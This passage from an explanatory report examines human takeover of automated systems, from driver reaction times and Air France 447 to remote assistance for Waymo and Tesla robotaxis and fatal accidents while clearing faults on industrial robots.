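A ten-second warning therefore gives Nadia 313 metres. If she takes the average 2.72 seconds to touch the controls, the car will have covered 85 metres, leaving her 228. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, would stop the car in about 70 metres, so she has room to brake more gently or look for the van first. In the 35 to 40 seconds that Merat's drivers took to settle, the car would travel between 1.1 and 1.25 kilometres.

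With a five-second warning, she has 156 metres. After 2.72 seconds she has 71 metres left, and if she brakes hard at that point, she stops about a metre short of the lorry. If she starts braking one second later, she hits the lorry at about 46 mph.

That one second matters more than the average does. Zhang and colleagues found that individual takeover times varied more where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82. A carmaker that set its warning time for the average driver would give slower drivers too little time. The lorry is also a fairly simple hazard, since braking in a straight line is enough. If the only safe response were to change lanes, Nadia would need to know about the van.

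A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would cover about 4 metres in 2.72 seconds. The video link would delay its operator slightly longer, but at that speed the robot could stop itself almost at once. The motorway evidence therefore applies to only a few of the robot's failures, such as a runaway on a steep hill.

### What a simulator leaves out

Nearly all of these figures come from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Researchers use simulators because they can't safely put a lorry in front of a volunteer at 70 mph, but simulators limit what they can learn about surprise.

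Participants in laboratory studies of automated driving expect something to go wrong. Most experiments also test the same people several times, and drivers took over one second faster the second time. A half-hour session can't reproduce the experience of an owner whose car has driven itself to work without trouble for a year, and who may be much less prepared than anyone in these studies.

The absence of danger could affect the results in either direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers who feel no risk have less reason to respond quickly, so people on a real road might be faster. Real fear might also make them brake or steer too hard. In a test-track study cited by Schwarz and colleagues, an external threat made little difference to how soon drivers first touched the controls. They took 2.3 seconds on average after an urgent signal alone and 2.1 seconds when there was also a threat,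 though people on a test track still expect to be tested.

The most serious limitation is that the published averages usually exclude participants who never took over, because they had no takeover time to report. The averages are therefore too low. Crashes are also likely to involve extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't be used to estimate crash risk or set a safe warning time.

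Even if each of the 4,556 participants had made one unexpected takeover and all had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about one in 1,500. This follows from a standard rule of thumb that the highest failure rate compatible with no failures in n attempts is about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet of cars that handed control to their drivers a million times a year would have more than 600 failed takeovers. To rule this out, carmakers would need records from real roads that included the cases where the driver never took over.

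### Stop, practise or automate

Bainbridge did not think people should attempt every rescue. Her answer depended on how costly it was to stop the process and how quickly the failure developed:

| Situation | Her recommendation |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Stop automatically |
| The process can be left for several minutes | Let a person work out what is wrong and shut it down |
| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | Train people in practised responses that buy time |
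| There are only a few seconds and no earlier warning | Automate the response reliably, whatever the cost |

Bainbridge thought nobody should build a process if automation could not respond reliably to the fastest failures and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Where a failure required more actions than a person could perform in time, she wanted the machine to do some of them and a highly practised operator to do the rest.

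Bainbridge wanted people to practise their responses often on a realistic simulator, until they no longer had to think about them. She also required designers to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. This is hard for a robot with a learned control program, because its designers may not be able to list the ways it could go wrong. A general response such as "brake and stay in lane" would cover many failures, but it would be wrong if the fault were in the brakes.

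Her reasoning about the fastest failures also limits her argument. She wrote that when a failure arrives within seconds and with no earlier signs, even the knowledge that comes from running the process would be useless. An operator who had been in control all morning would then be little better off than one who had only watched, so giving people back the routine work would not help with such failures.

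A car that gives a ten-second warning on a motorway fits her scheme badly. Stopping in a live lane is dangerous, and ten seconds is too short for a driver to think the problem through. The driver has to rely on practised responses, but most drivers have never rehearsed a takeover. In the meta-analysis, people were faster on their second takeover, which suggests that rehearsal would help, although they repeated the exercise soon after the first. Zhang and colleagues recommend training drivers to take over, and giving them more time through better sensors or communication between vehicles, instead of inventing new kinds of warning. The simulated car in the American study could also slow down, pull over and stop if the driver did nothing.

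### Comparing a person with a machine

Bainbridge's rule does not define what counts as cheap or unacceptable. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offered a way to calculate whether a person or a machine should be responsible for detecting a failure. The method compares the expected value of each choice, using the probability of a failure, how often the person and the machine would each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and the costs and benefits of the outcomes.

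A simple version measures every cost against what would have happened if the response had been correct. With p for the probability that there really is a failure:

expected cost = (p × miss rate × cost of a miss) + ((1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

The company works this out for the person and the machine and chooses the lower figure.

The figures in this example are invented. A delivery robot is going downhill when its brake sensor gives an odd reading. The brakes are actually failing in 1 out of 100 such cases. If they are failing and nobody stops the robot in time, the crash costs £5,000. A needless stop costs £20.

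| Who decides whether to stop | Failures missed | Needless stops when the brakes are sound | Expected cost of each odd reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with five seconds | 40% | 2% | £20.40 |
| Operator with two minutes | 3% | 2% | £1.90 |
| Automatic system | 5% | 30% | £8.44 |

The automatic system is better on a steep hill, where the operator has five seconds, even though it stops needlessly in nearly a third of cases, but the operator is better on a gentle slope that leaves two minutes. This is much the same answer as Bainbridge's rule gives, but it depends on the cost of a needless stop. If a needless stop blocked a busy road and cost £100, the automatic system would cost an average of £32.20 per reading and the hurried operator £21.98. The operator would then be cheaper but would still miss 40% of brake failures, which is a good reason to buy a better sensor or avoid the hill.

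Sheridan and Parasuraman note that their method can also compare different forms of automation. Suppose that the robot in the original example stops immediately, and the operator then looks at the cameras and decides whether to restart it, without the five-second limit. If a needless stop now costs only £2 and the operator never restarts a robot whose brakes are failing, the expected cost falls to £3.09.

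Sometimes the calculation leaves a person with nothing useful to decide. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses a case from a milk plant in which an alert indicates that a container is empty and ready for cleaning. A needless walk to inspect the container costs 750 shekels, while cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040. The alert is so reliable that when the operator agrees with it, the chance that the container still holds milk is only 0.00003, and the expected cost of starting the cleaning is well under one shekel. The best policy is to start cleaning even when the operator suspects that the alert is false, so asking for the operator's judgement can only add delay or error to this decision.

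The method's weakness is that it needs numbers that can be hard to estimate. A company may not know how often a rare failure occurs, and an operator's miss rate depends on how busy, practised and surprised they are. A miss rate measured in a simulator, with volunteers who expect trouble, would be lower than the operator's real one. An average can also hide a small chance of a disaster. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and a company might reasonably choose the arrangement with the least bad worst case, even if it does worse on average.

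### Air France 447

The hardest case for any of these rules is when people have several minutes and still don't recover. On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, AeroSafety World (2012), it went from cruising at 35,000 feet to hitting the Atlantic within four and a half minutes. All 216 passengers and 12 crew died.

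The official investigation was the work of the BEA, the French air accident bureau. Its account, BEA's *Final Report* (2012), sets out the sequence as follows:

1. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that the aircraft uses to measure its airspeed, and the measured speeds no longer agreed.
2. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections.
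3. The pilots made control inputs that destabilised the flight path.
4. They did not connect the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for dealing with it.
5. They were late to recognise that the aircraft had deviated from its path.

Air France Flight 447 stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. The captain had left the cockpit before the events leading to the stall began, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), so two copilots were at the controls.

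Poor awareness, weak skills and too little time made each other worse. The pilots had to work out what was happening from instruments that disagreed, while flying an aircraft that the autopilot had been flying a moment before. Their own inputs then caused a second problem, which they also had to diagnose. Bainbridge had described the same difficulty for plant operators who were out of practice.

Four and a half minutes is nearly seven times as long as Merat's drivers took to steady their cars. But the pilots could not spend all of it thinking, because the aircraft would not stay as it was in the meantime. Their first control input was part of the problem. A practised response that kept the aircraft steady, as Bainbridge recommended, might have given them time to find the right procedure.

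One objection is that none of this shows a problem with automation. The probes iced up, and a pilot flying by hand would have seen the same contradictory speeds. The crew had a procedure for lost airspeed and did not apply it. On this view, better probes would have prevented the accident and better training would have let the crew survive it, whether a pilot or the autopilot had been flying beforehand. Hollnagel and Dekker explain the 737 MAX crashes in a similar way, saying that the pilots lacked knowledge nobody had given them.

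The objection is right that the autopilot disconnected because the probes failed. But faulty readings explain only why the crew had to take over, not why they then destabilised the aircraft. Inadequate training is a better explanation of that, but automation is part of this explanation, because when an autopilot flies nearly all of the cruise, pilots get little routine practice in hand-flying at that height and need training to provide it. A pilot who had already been flying by hand would also have known what nose angle and engine power were keeping the aircraft level, and could have held them while the speed readings were unreliable.

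The accident can't show how much difference flying by hand would have made. BEA's sequence of events does not distinguish a skill the pilots had lost from one they had never learned. Flying by hand for hours across an ocean would also tire pilots and cause other mistakes. To separate the effect of the sudden takeover from a lack of skill, researchers would have to give equally trained crews the same loss of airspeed readings in a simulator, some while flying by hand and others just after the autopilot had disconnected. If the crews flying by hand recovered more often, the takeover would explain part of the danger; if both groups did equally badly, it would explain little.

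## One person supervising many robots from a distance

The Air France pilots had one aircraft to save and were sitting in it, but the operator of a fleet of delivery robots may be responsible for dozens, all of them miles away. Suppose Leila is one of these operators. She doesn't watch the robots that are running well. When one gets stuck, its request for help joins a queue and its camera pictures appear on her screen. She deals with the problem, and a minute later she is looking at a different robot in another town.

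Sharing an operator changes which of Bainbridge's claims matter. Leila isn't watching for rare faults, so a vigilance decrement can't make her miss one. But she sees each robot only when it is already in trouble, so she knows nothing about the street or what the robot has just tried. She is always in Colin's position, taking over a robot she has not been following. And if a robot fails silently, it sends no request, so nobody at the company will be looking.

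### Advice and remote driving

A distant person can help a robot in two ways. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice, and the robot keeps control of its own movement. In remote driving, the person controls the movement directly.

Most of the evidence comes from driverless taxis. Waymo runs the best-documented fleet and calls its operators remote assistance agents. According to Waymo's 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry, their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An agent answers one request, usually within seconds, and returns to a general pool, so the car's next request may go to someone else.

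At Motional, another robotaxi company, a car that meets an unusual obstruction stops and proposes a plan, which the agent approves or replaces. This looks like management by consent, except that the car can override the agent's approval after a final check. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Engineers call this stable, stopped state a minimal risk condition.

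Remote advice is too slow to prevent a collision, and Waymo does not claim that it can. In January 2026 one of its cars braked from 17 mph but still hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that an agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The car did the braking and the agent dealt with the aftermath, which is consistent with Bainbridge's rule that the fastest failures need an automatic response.

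Remote driving requires more of the operator, who needs a good connection, a feel for the controls and an accurate idea of what surrounds the vehicle. Tesla told Markey that its operators may drive a robotaxi as a last resort. They can take control only at 2 mph or less and can't exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it onto the shoulder of a fast road, but said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.

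### Working out the fan-out

The number of robots that one operator can supervise without a loss of performance is called the fan-out. A simple estimate needs only two figures: how long a robot can run before it needs help, known as its neglect time, and how long each intervention takes. While one robot runs by itself, the operator can help others, so:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ intervention time) + 1

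If Leila's robots each run for ten minutes before needing help, and each rescue takes two minutes, she can help five others before the first needs her again. Her fan-out, the number of robots she can supervise at once, is therefore six. With six robots she works without a pause, and the estimate holds only if they need help one at a time.

Cummings and Mitchell added the time that robots spend waiting. A robot may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help, because she is busy with another robot, or because she has to work out what is going on before she can act. With these terms the formula becomes:

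fan-out = neglect time ÷ (intervention time + time unnoticed + time in the queue + time to regain awareness) + 1

If each of Leila's robots waits one minute for each of the three reasons, the denominator rises from two minutes to five and her fan-out falls from six to three. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of unmanned aircraft, including the waits cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could control by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay. Even when the aircraft acted without waiting for approval, the prediction fell by 36%.

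The formula is only a rough guide. Adding the queue to the denominator penalizes poor service, but a waiting robot doesn't take up any of the operator's time. The length of the queue also depends on how many robots she has, which is what the formula is supposed to calculate. But the formula does explain why doubling the neglect time may not double the fan-out. If robots need help less often, Leila may take longer to understand each case.

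An automatic help request eliminates most of the time a failure would otherwise go unnoticed, because it shows the operator which robot needs help. If a robot fails without sending a request, the failure could go unnoticed for hours.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo has published enough figures for a rough calculation. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars for each agent. It does not publish how long a request takes an agent, so assume 30 seconds. One agent then needs about 21 minutes to answer one request from each of 43 cars:

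43 × 30 seconds = 1,290 seconds, or about 21 minutes

If each car sent requests more often than that, the agents could not keep up even if they never paused. The cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week, and in that time seventy agents each answering two requests a minute could handle about 1.4 million requests, or about 3.5 per ride.

Even occasional long cases would change this result. After a shooting in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car got in the way of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer, in contact with Waymo, took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car. The episode lasted under three minutes, and the ambulance found another route. If one request in 50 occupied an agent for ten minutes and the rest took 30 seconds, the average would rise to about 41 seconds. The agents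 would then be fully busy if each car asked for help every 30 minutes, rather than every 21.

Some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any moment, which makes the agents' load lighter. Waymo also told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. But the 70 agents include the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and the police, and each request can go only to an agent with the right certification. The fleet has also grown. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, listed 3,871 Waymo cars in a recall that June. Seventy agents would then have had about 55 cars each, but Waymo may have hired more.

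When requests arrive at random, waits are much shorter if all the agents share all the cars. Under standard queueing assumptions, if 70 pooled agents were busy 90% of the time, the average request would wait only about a second, because one of them is nearly always about to finish. If each agent served a fixed group of 43 cars and was equally busy, the average wait would be several minutes. Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent is therefore less alarming on an ordinary day than it sounds, though the drawback of pooling is that no agent follows any particular car.

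### Sending each failure to the right person

Pooling works best if the people are interchangeable, but some failures suit one person better than another. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested a way of choosing who should handle each failure. A nursing robot collected medicines from shelves and put them in a container, and the researchers staged failures such as a bad grasp or a medicine hidden behind another. Twenty people took part in pairs, with one person working in the same space as the robot and the other supervising it through a screen. Both solved Sudoku puzzles in the meantime.

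In some trials the robot's software sent each failure to one of the two people at random. In others it chose the person based on how urgent the failure was, how much work each had already done, and estimates from earlier rescues of each person's physical ability, mental ability and responsiveness. Choosing this way raised the share of failures that the pair resolved within the time limit from 69% to 85%. The robot's total wait for solutions fell from about 313 seconds to 258, and people solved just as many puzzles.

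The gap between people beside the robot and remote operators was larger than the gain from better allocation. With random allocation, people beside the robot met the time limit in about 99% of cases and remote operators in 40.5%. Better allocation raised the remote figure only to 55%. Remote operators did worse partly because they can't pick up an object that is too big for the robot's gripper. They also can't change a robotaxi's flat tyre, which is why companies keep crews in the field.

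The experiment used only one robot, so it doesn't measure fan-out, and the two people had no other robots waiting for their attention. The software also had advance information about which kinds of failure could occur and what each one required. An unfamiliar kind of failure would be harder to assign. Genua and colleagues propose to study larger teams next.

### When the cars all ask at once

Fan-out calculations assume that robots get into trouble independently. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car could also send a human agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and it waited for the reply.

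In a filing the following month, Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that traffic signals began failing around noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests to its agents rose far above their usual volume, agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions where the signals were out. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reports that at 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day.

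Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to go and retrieve the car. The count overstates the effect of the dark signals, since Waymo says it includes stops due to ordinary congestion and erratic drivers, but it leaves out shorter stops.

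Suppose that 700 cars are out, and that each reaches a dark traffic signal after every two minutes of driving and asks for confirmation every time. If all 70 agents drop everything else and answer each request in 30 seconds, they can handle 140 requests a minute. Keeping the cars moving without a queue would take about 280 answers a minute. At 140, each car gets one answer every five minutes, so it drives for two minutes and then stands at a junction for three.

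The true wait could be longer, because a car that gets its answer may still be unable to move. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that agents might have to free certain cars first or several together. This is difficult if the system treats every request as a separate case, because a car correctly told to go still can't move until someone moves the one in front.

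The agents were overloaded because the cars were set to request confirmation, not because the cars couldn't drive. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that it had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment. The requests had caused no difficulty in smaller power cuts, but in a large one they left cars that could probably have crossed blocking the road. A stop is a minimal risk condition only in a reasonable place to stop, which excludes the middle of a junction on a fire engine's route.

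The burden also fell on people outside the company. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. The dispatchers were in effect a second group of remote operators, but they had no access to the cars.

Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the fan-out work with Mitchell, concluded that companies need more people in reserve. She told Reuters that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (*Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). In the invented example, the company would need twice as many agents, and most would have little to do on a normal day. They would then be rusty when the emergency came, which is the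 problem Bainbridge described.

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. An alert now warns staff when questions about dead signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a whole district as without power so that its cars ask less often. If the 700 cars asked at only one dead signal in five, they would send at most 70 requests a minute, half of what the agents could answer. This approach is cheaper, and probably better when hundreds of questions have the same answer, but it works only for emergencies that somebody has anticipated.

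San Francisco has since had other kinds of robotaxi failure. In July 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) described Waymo cars that ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours. Remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery. On 18 November, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. The following week, Waymo withdrew its cars from the city indefinitely before more storms arrived, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). This kept the cars from all getting stuck together, but it also left the city without the service.

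### A wrong answer in Austin

Too many requests caused the San Francisco jam, but in Austin an agent gave the wrong answer to a single request from a car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, described the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

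At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of a bus. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The street had two through-lanes in each direction with no barrier between them.

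A Waymo car with nobody in it was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus coming the other way. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another vehicle passed on its right while it waited. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same, but nobody crashed.

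Waymo describes remote assistance as an added safeguard, but in this case the car obeyed the law until a remote worker's advice led it to pass the bus. Five drivers at the scene did the same, though that is a weak defence of a system meant to avoid human errors.

Much of what would explain the answer is still unknown:

- what the agent could see, and how clearly;
- how long the agent looked, and how many other requests were waiting;
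- whether the agent misread the scene, misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong button;
- what the car would have done if no answer had come;
- how much weight its software gave to the reply against its own cameras.

The agent may have made the mistake because they had not watched the bus pull in and the arms swing out, as a driver in the street could have. Bainbridge's argument about missing knowledge would suggest this explanation. But the flashing lights and the arms were visible at that moment, so an agent with a good picture should not have needed the earlier context. Approval fatigue is another possibility, if nearly every such question concerns something harmless. The NTSB's account contains no evidence that favours one of these explanations over the others.

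### The school-bus investigations

The Austin case is one of a series of such cases, most of which may not have involved remote agents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which listed the fleet in its June recall, opened its first inquiry on 17 October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, Georgia. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that other such incidents had probably happened already.

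In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could start moving again before the bus's signals turned off. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the software could determine that the car was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. This was a silent failure. On this account, the software detected no uncertainty that would have triggered a request to an agent. School officials reported the violations.

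Waymo said it had installed a correction by 17 November 2025. Three days later, Austin's school district asked the company to keep its cars away while children were getting on and off buses. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused, and that the company received its 20th citation of the school year on 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The wrong answer from Michigan came six weeks after that citation. The NTSB mentions another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

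On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that most of the incidents happened after the correction date. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although school buses hardly run in the summer and a citation requires somebody to record the violation.

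NHTSA wants to know what caused the later incidents. Better software could solve the problem if the software kept misjudging buses by itself. But if remote agents gave wrong answers in several cases, correcting the software's own reasoning would not have helped, because the cars were doing what people told them. The NTSB has not named a probable cause for the January case and says it intends to recommend ways to prevent similar ones.

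### What the companies would not tell the senator

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 about their remote operators. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, summarises the replies. None of the companies disclosed how often its operators intervene. This is the most serious gap for anyone judging the staffing, because fan-out depends on neglect time, which can be worked out from the intervention rate. With Waymo's figure, readers could compare the 21-minute calculation with what its cars actually do.

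The companies had some reasons for refusing. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told Markey that firms measure interventions differently, so a comparison could mislead. Waymo said that the number of requests was not material to its cars' performance. They are right that a check for litter on the back seat should not count the same as a question about a school bus. But the companies could publish separate totals for each kind of request, along with the average and the busiest hour. Motional came closest, saying that unusual static obstacles had fallen from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These are shares, so the total number of interactions could have gone up or down.

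Markey's office also criticised the delays in the video link. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and Waymo's were 150 for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4.7 metres at 35 mph, so an operator steering it would see the road as it looked from that far back. In remote assistance, by contrast, Waymo's agents take seconds to look and answer, so an extra tenth of a second is hard to notice, and many of the cars that ask for help are standing still. The office says that no research has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance.

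Waymo was the only company with operators abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence but don't need an American one. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence does not show knowledge of American road rules. The concern is reasonable for questions that depend on those rules, such as when to stop for a school bus, but the Austin case supports it only weakly because the agent who answered was in Michigan. Nobody has published error rates for the two groups, which would be better evidence than the licences they hold.

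All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would disregard dangerous advice. Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Markey's office replied that the Austin car had followed unsafe guidance. Both can be true because a car can check some kinds of advice better than others. When an agent suggests a path, the car can check it against its own sensors and avoid hitting a cyclist. When a car requests help to determine whether a bus has active signals, its software is uncertain, so it has much less to check the answer against. The request would also be pointless if the car relied on its own view regardless. The assurance is therefore more believable for collisions with things the car can detect than for facts it needs a person to supply.

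The companies' assurance also applies only while the car keeps control. When an operator drives remotely, the operator's mistakes affect the car's movement more directly. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin of Tesla robotaxis that operators were driving remotely. It relays a TechCrunch report on data that Tesla had previously kept confidential. In July 2025 an employee in the car, whom Tesla calls a safety monitor, asked for help. A remote operator took over, increased the speed, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Both times a safety monitor was behind the wheel and there were no passengers.

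The second crash happened within the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Markey two months later. A low limit makes crashes less severe, but it doesn't give the operator a better view of a kerb or a barricade. Both operators took over when the car was already in difficulty, and both cars had somebody inside who could see the surroundings directly. Two crashes can't show how risky remote driving is, because Tesla has not published how often its operators do it.

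## Clearing faults by hand in factories and warehouses

Operators in factories and warehouses often have to walk up to a faulty robot and reach into it, which can put them in physical danger that a remote robotaxi operator does not face. Many industrial robots work behind fences or in closed areas called cells, so people have little reason to go near one while it is running well. They go in to clear a jam, clean a sensor, repair a part or change the program.

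Suppose Grace looks after a robot arm that stacks boxes on pallets inside a cell. A typical intervention might go like this:

1. The line stops. The screen reports that there is no box at the pick-up point, although Grace can see one there.
2. She goes in through the gate, because she can't reach the sensor from outside.
3. She can't tell what the cause is. The sensor may be dusty, the box crooked or a cable loose, so she leans in to look.
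4. The machine still has energy in it. The motors have power, compressed air holds the gripper shut, and the raised arm could fall if its brake let go.
5. The robot restarts. Grace wipes the sensor, which now detects the box, and the program carries on from where it stopped.

While the arm was stacking boxes, Grace could easily predict its movements because it repeated them all day. When it stops halfway through a cycle, it looks switched off even if it is only waiting for a signal, and she may not know which signal or which way it will move next. Stopping and requesting help is the mildest kind of failure for a delivery robot on a pavement, but when the arm stops, a person comes within its reach to clear the fault.

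### A lock for each person

Lockout means cutting off all of a machine's energy and locking it off before anyone goes in. Everyone who enters hangs up their own padlock and keeps the key, so the machine can't start until the last person has come out. They also have to make any stored energy safe, for example by letting out compressed air and lowering the arm. Tagout adds a label warning others not to switch the machine on.

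The locks matter because people lose track of who is inside. On 21 September 2026, two workers entered the working area of a pallet-stacking robot at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea, to check a fault. According to a company filing cited in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026), one of them came out, thought the other had too, and pressed the reset button. The robot crushed the man still inside, who died four days later. Police presume much the same sequence but are still investigating, according to 서울신문's *[속보] 로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026).

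KNN's *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (2026) reports that labour ministry investigators found that nobody had applied lockout or tagout and that the dead man usually drove a forklift. If he had applied his own lock, his colleague could not have restarted the robot, whatever the colleague believed.

A switch on the gate gives less protection. It can stop the robot when the gate opens, but it can't detect whether someone is inside when the gate is closed. In a 2019 case listed in The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, a worker went into a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door. The robot arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines.

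Lockout can't cover every part of the job, because some faults show up only while the robot is moving. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 63-year-old worker who adjusted a sensor in 2018 and then asked for a restart to check the fix. The worker watched three robots complete two cycles, went in during the third, and died when one of them came down. For close-up checks, engineers can provide an enabling device, a hand-held switch that lets the robot move only while the person holds it.

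### Deaths without a denominator

The best count of deaths comes from Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*. He searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths:

- 34 involved stationary robots, and 7 involved mobile ones;
- in 32, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power;
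- 24 descriptions mentioned maintenance of the robot;
- 17 of those 24 gave the type of maintenance, and in 12 it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

All these figures are probably too low. A keyword search misses accidents whose descriptions use other words, and a brief description may leave out what the person was doing. Maintenance appeared in the descriptions of 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that, but Layne warns that the later descriptions were more detailed.

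Layne also describes a warehouse worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed them. The sequence was the same as Grace's, except that there was no fenced cell to enter.

The count doesn't show how dangerous it is to clear a fault. Fences keep people away from robots for most of the working day, so we would expect most deaths to happen during interventions even if each intervention were quite safe. Researchers also need to know how many interventions ended without injury, which few sources record. Twelve deaths in 26 years would be about one for every 2.2 million faults if American workers cleared a million robot faults a year, but one for every 217 million if they cleared 100 million a year.

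Even knowing the number of robots would help a little in interpreting the death counts. Layne counted seven to nine deaths in each five- or six-year period, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories followed the world trend, deaths per robot probably fell.

Injury counts have the same gap. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examined 369 accidents reported in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, of which 355 (96%) were in manufacturing. Manufacturers used 89% of the country's industrial robots, so their robots were involved in somewhat more accidents than their share would suggest. But these figures don't show how often people went near the robots.

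*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* analysed the written accounts in severe injury reports sent to OSHA, the American safety regulator. It recommends guards that can detect individual extremities, and says efforts to limit harm after contact should focus on finger amputations. It also calls for more detailed and structured accounts, because researchers can't classify details that the reports leave out.

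Limited evidence from Sweden and Japan suggests the same pattern. Layne notes that OSHA has cited findings from the two countries that many robot injuries happen during maintenance, repair, testing, setup and programming. This summary gives no rate, but agreement between countries makes it less likely that the pattern comes from how one country keeps records.

Recent court cases are similar. In Queensland, Australia, a robot arm reactivated in January 2025 and knocked over a worker, breaking three of the worker's ribs. OWHSP (2026), the state's work safety prosecutor, reports that the food-packaging company had no procedure for isolating the machine. The company pleaded guilty and was fined 125,000 Australian dollars in July 2026. Cases like this confirm that the accidents still happen, but not how often, because prosecutors do not bring cases about interventions that went well.

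### A death in Alabama

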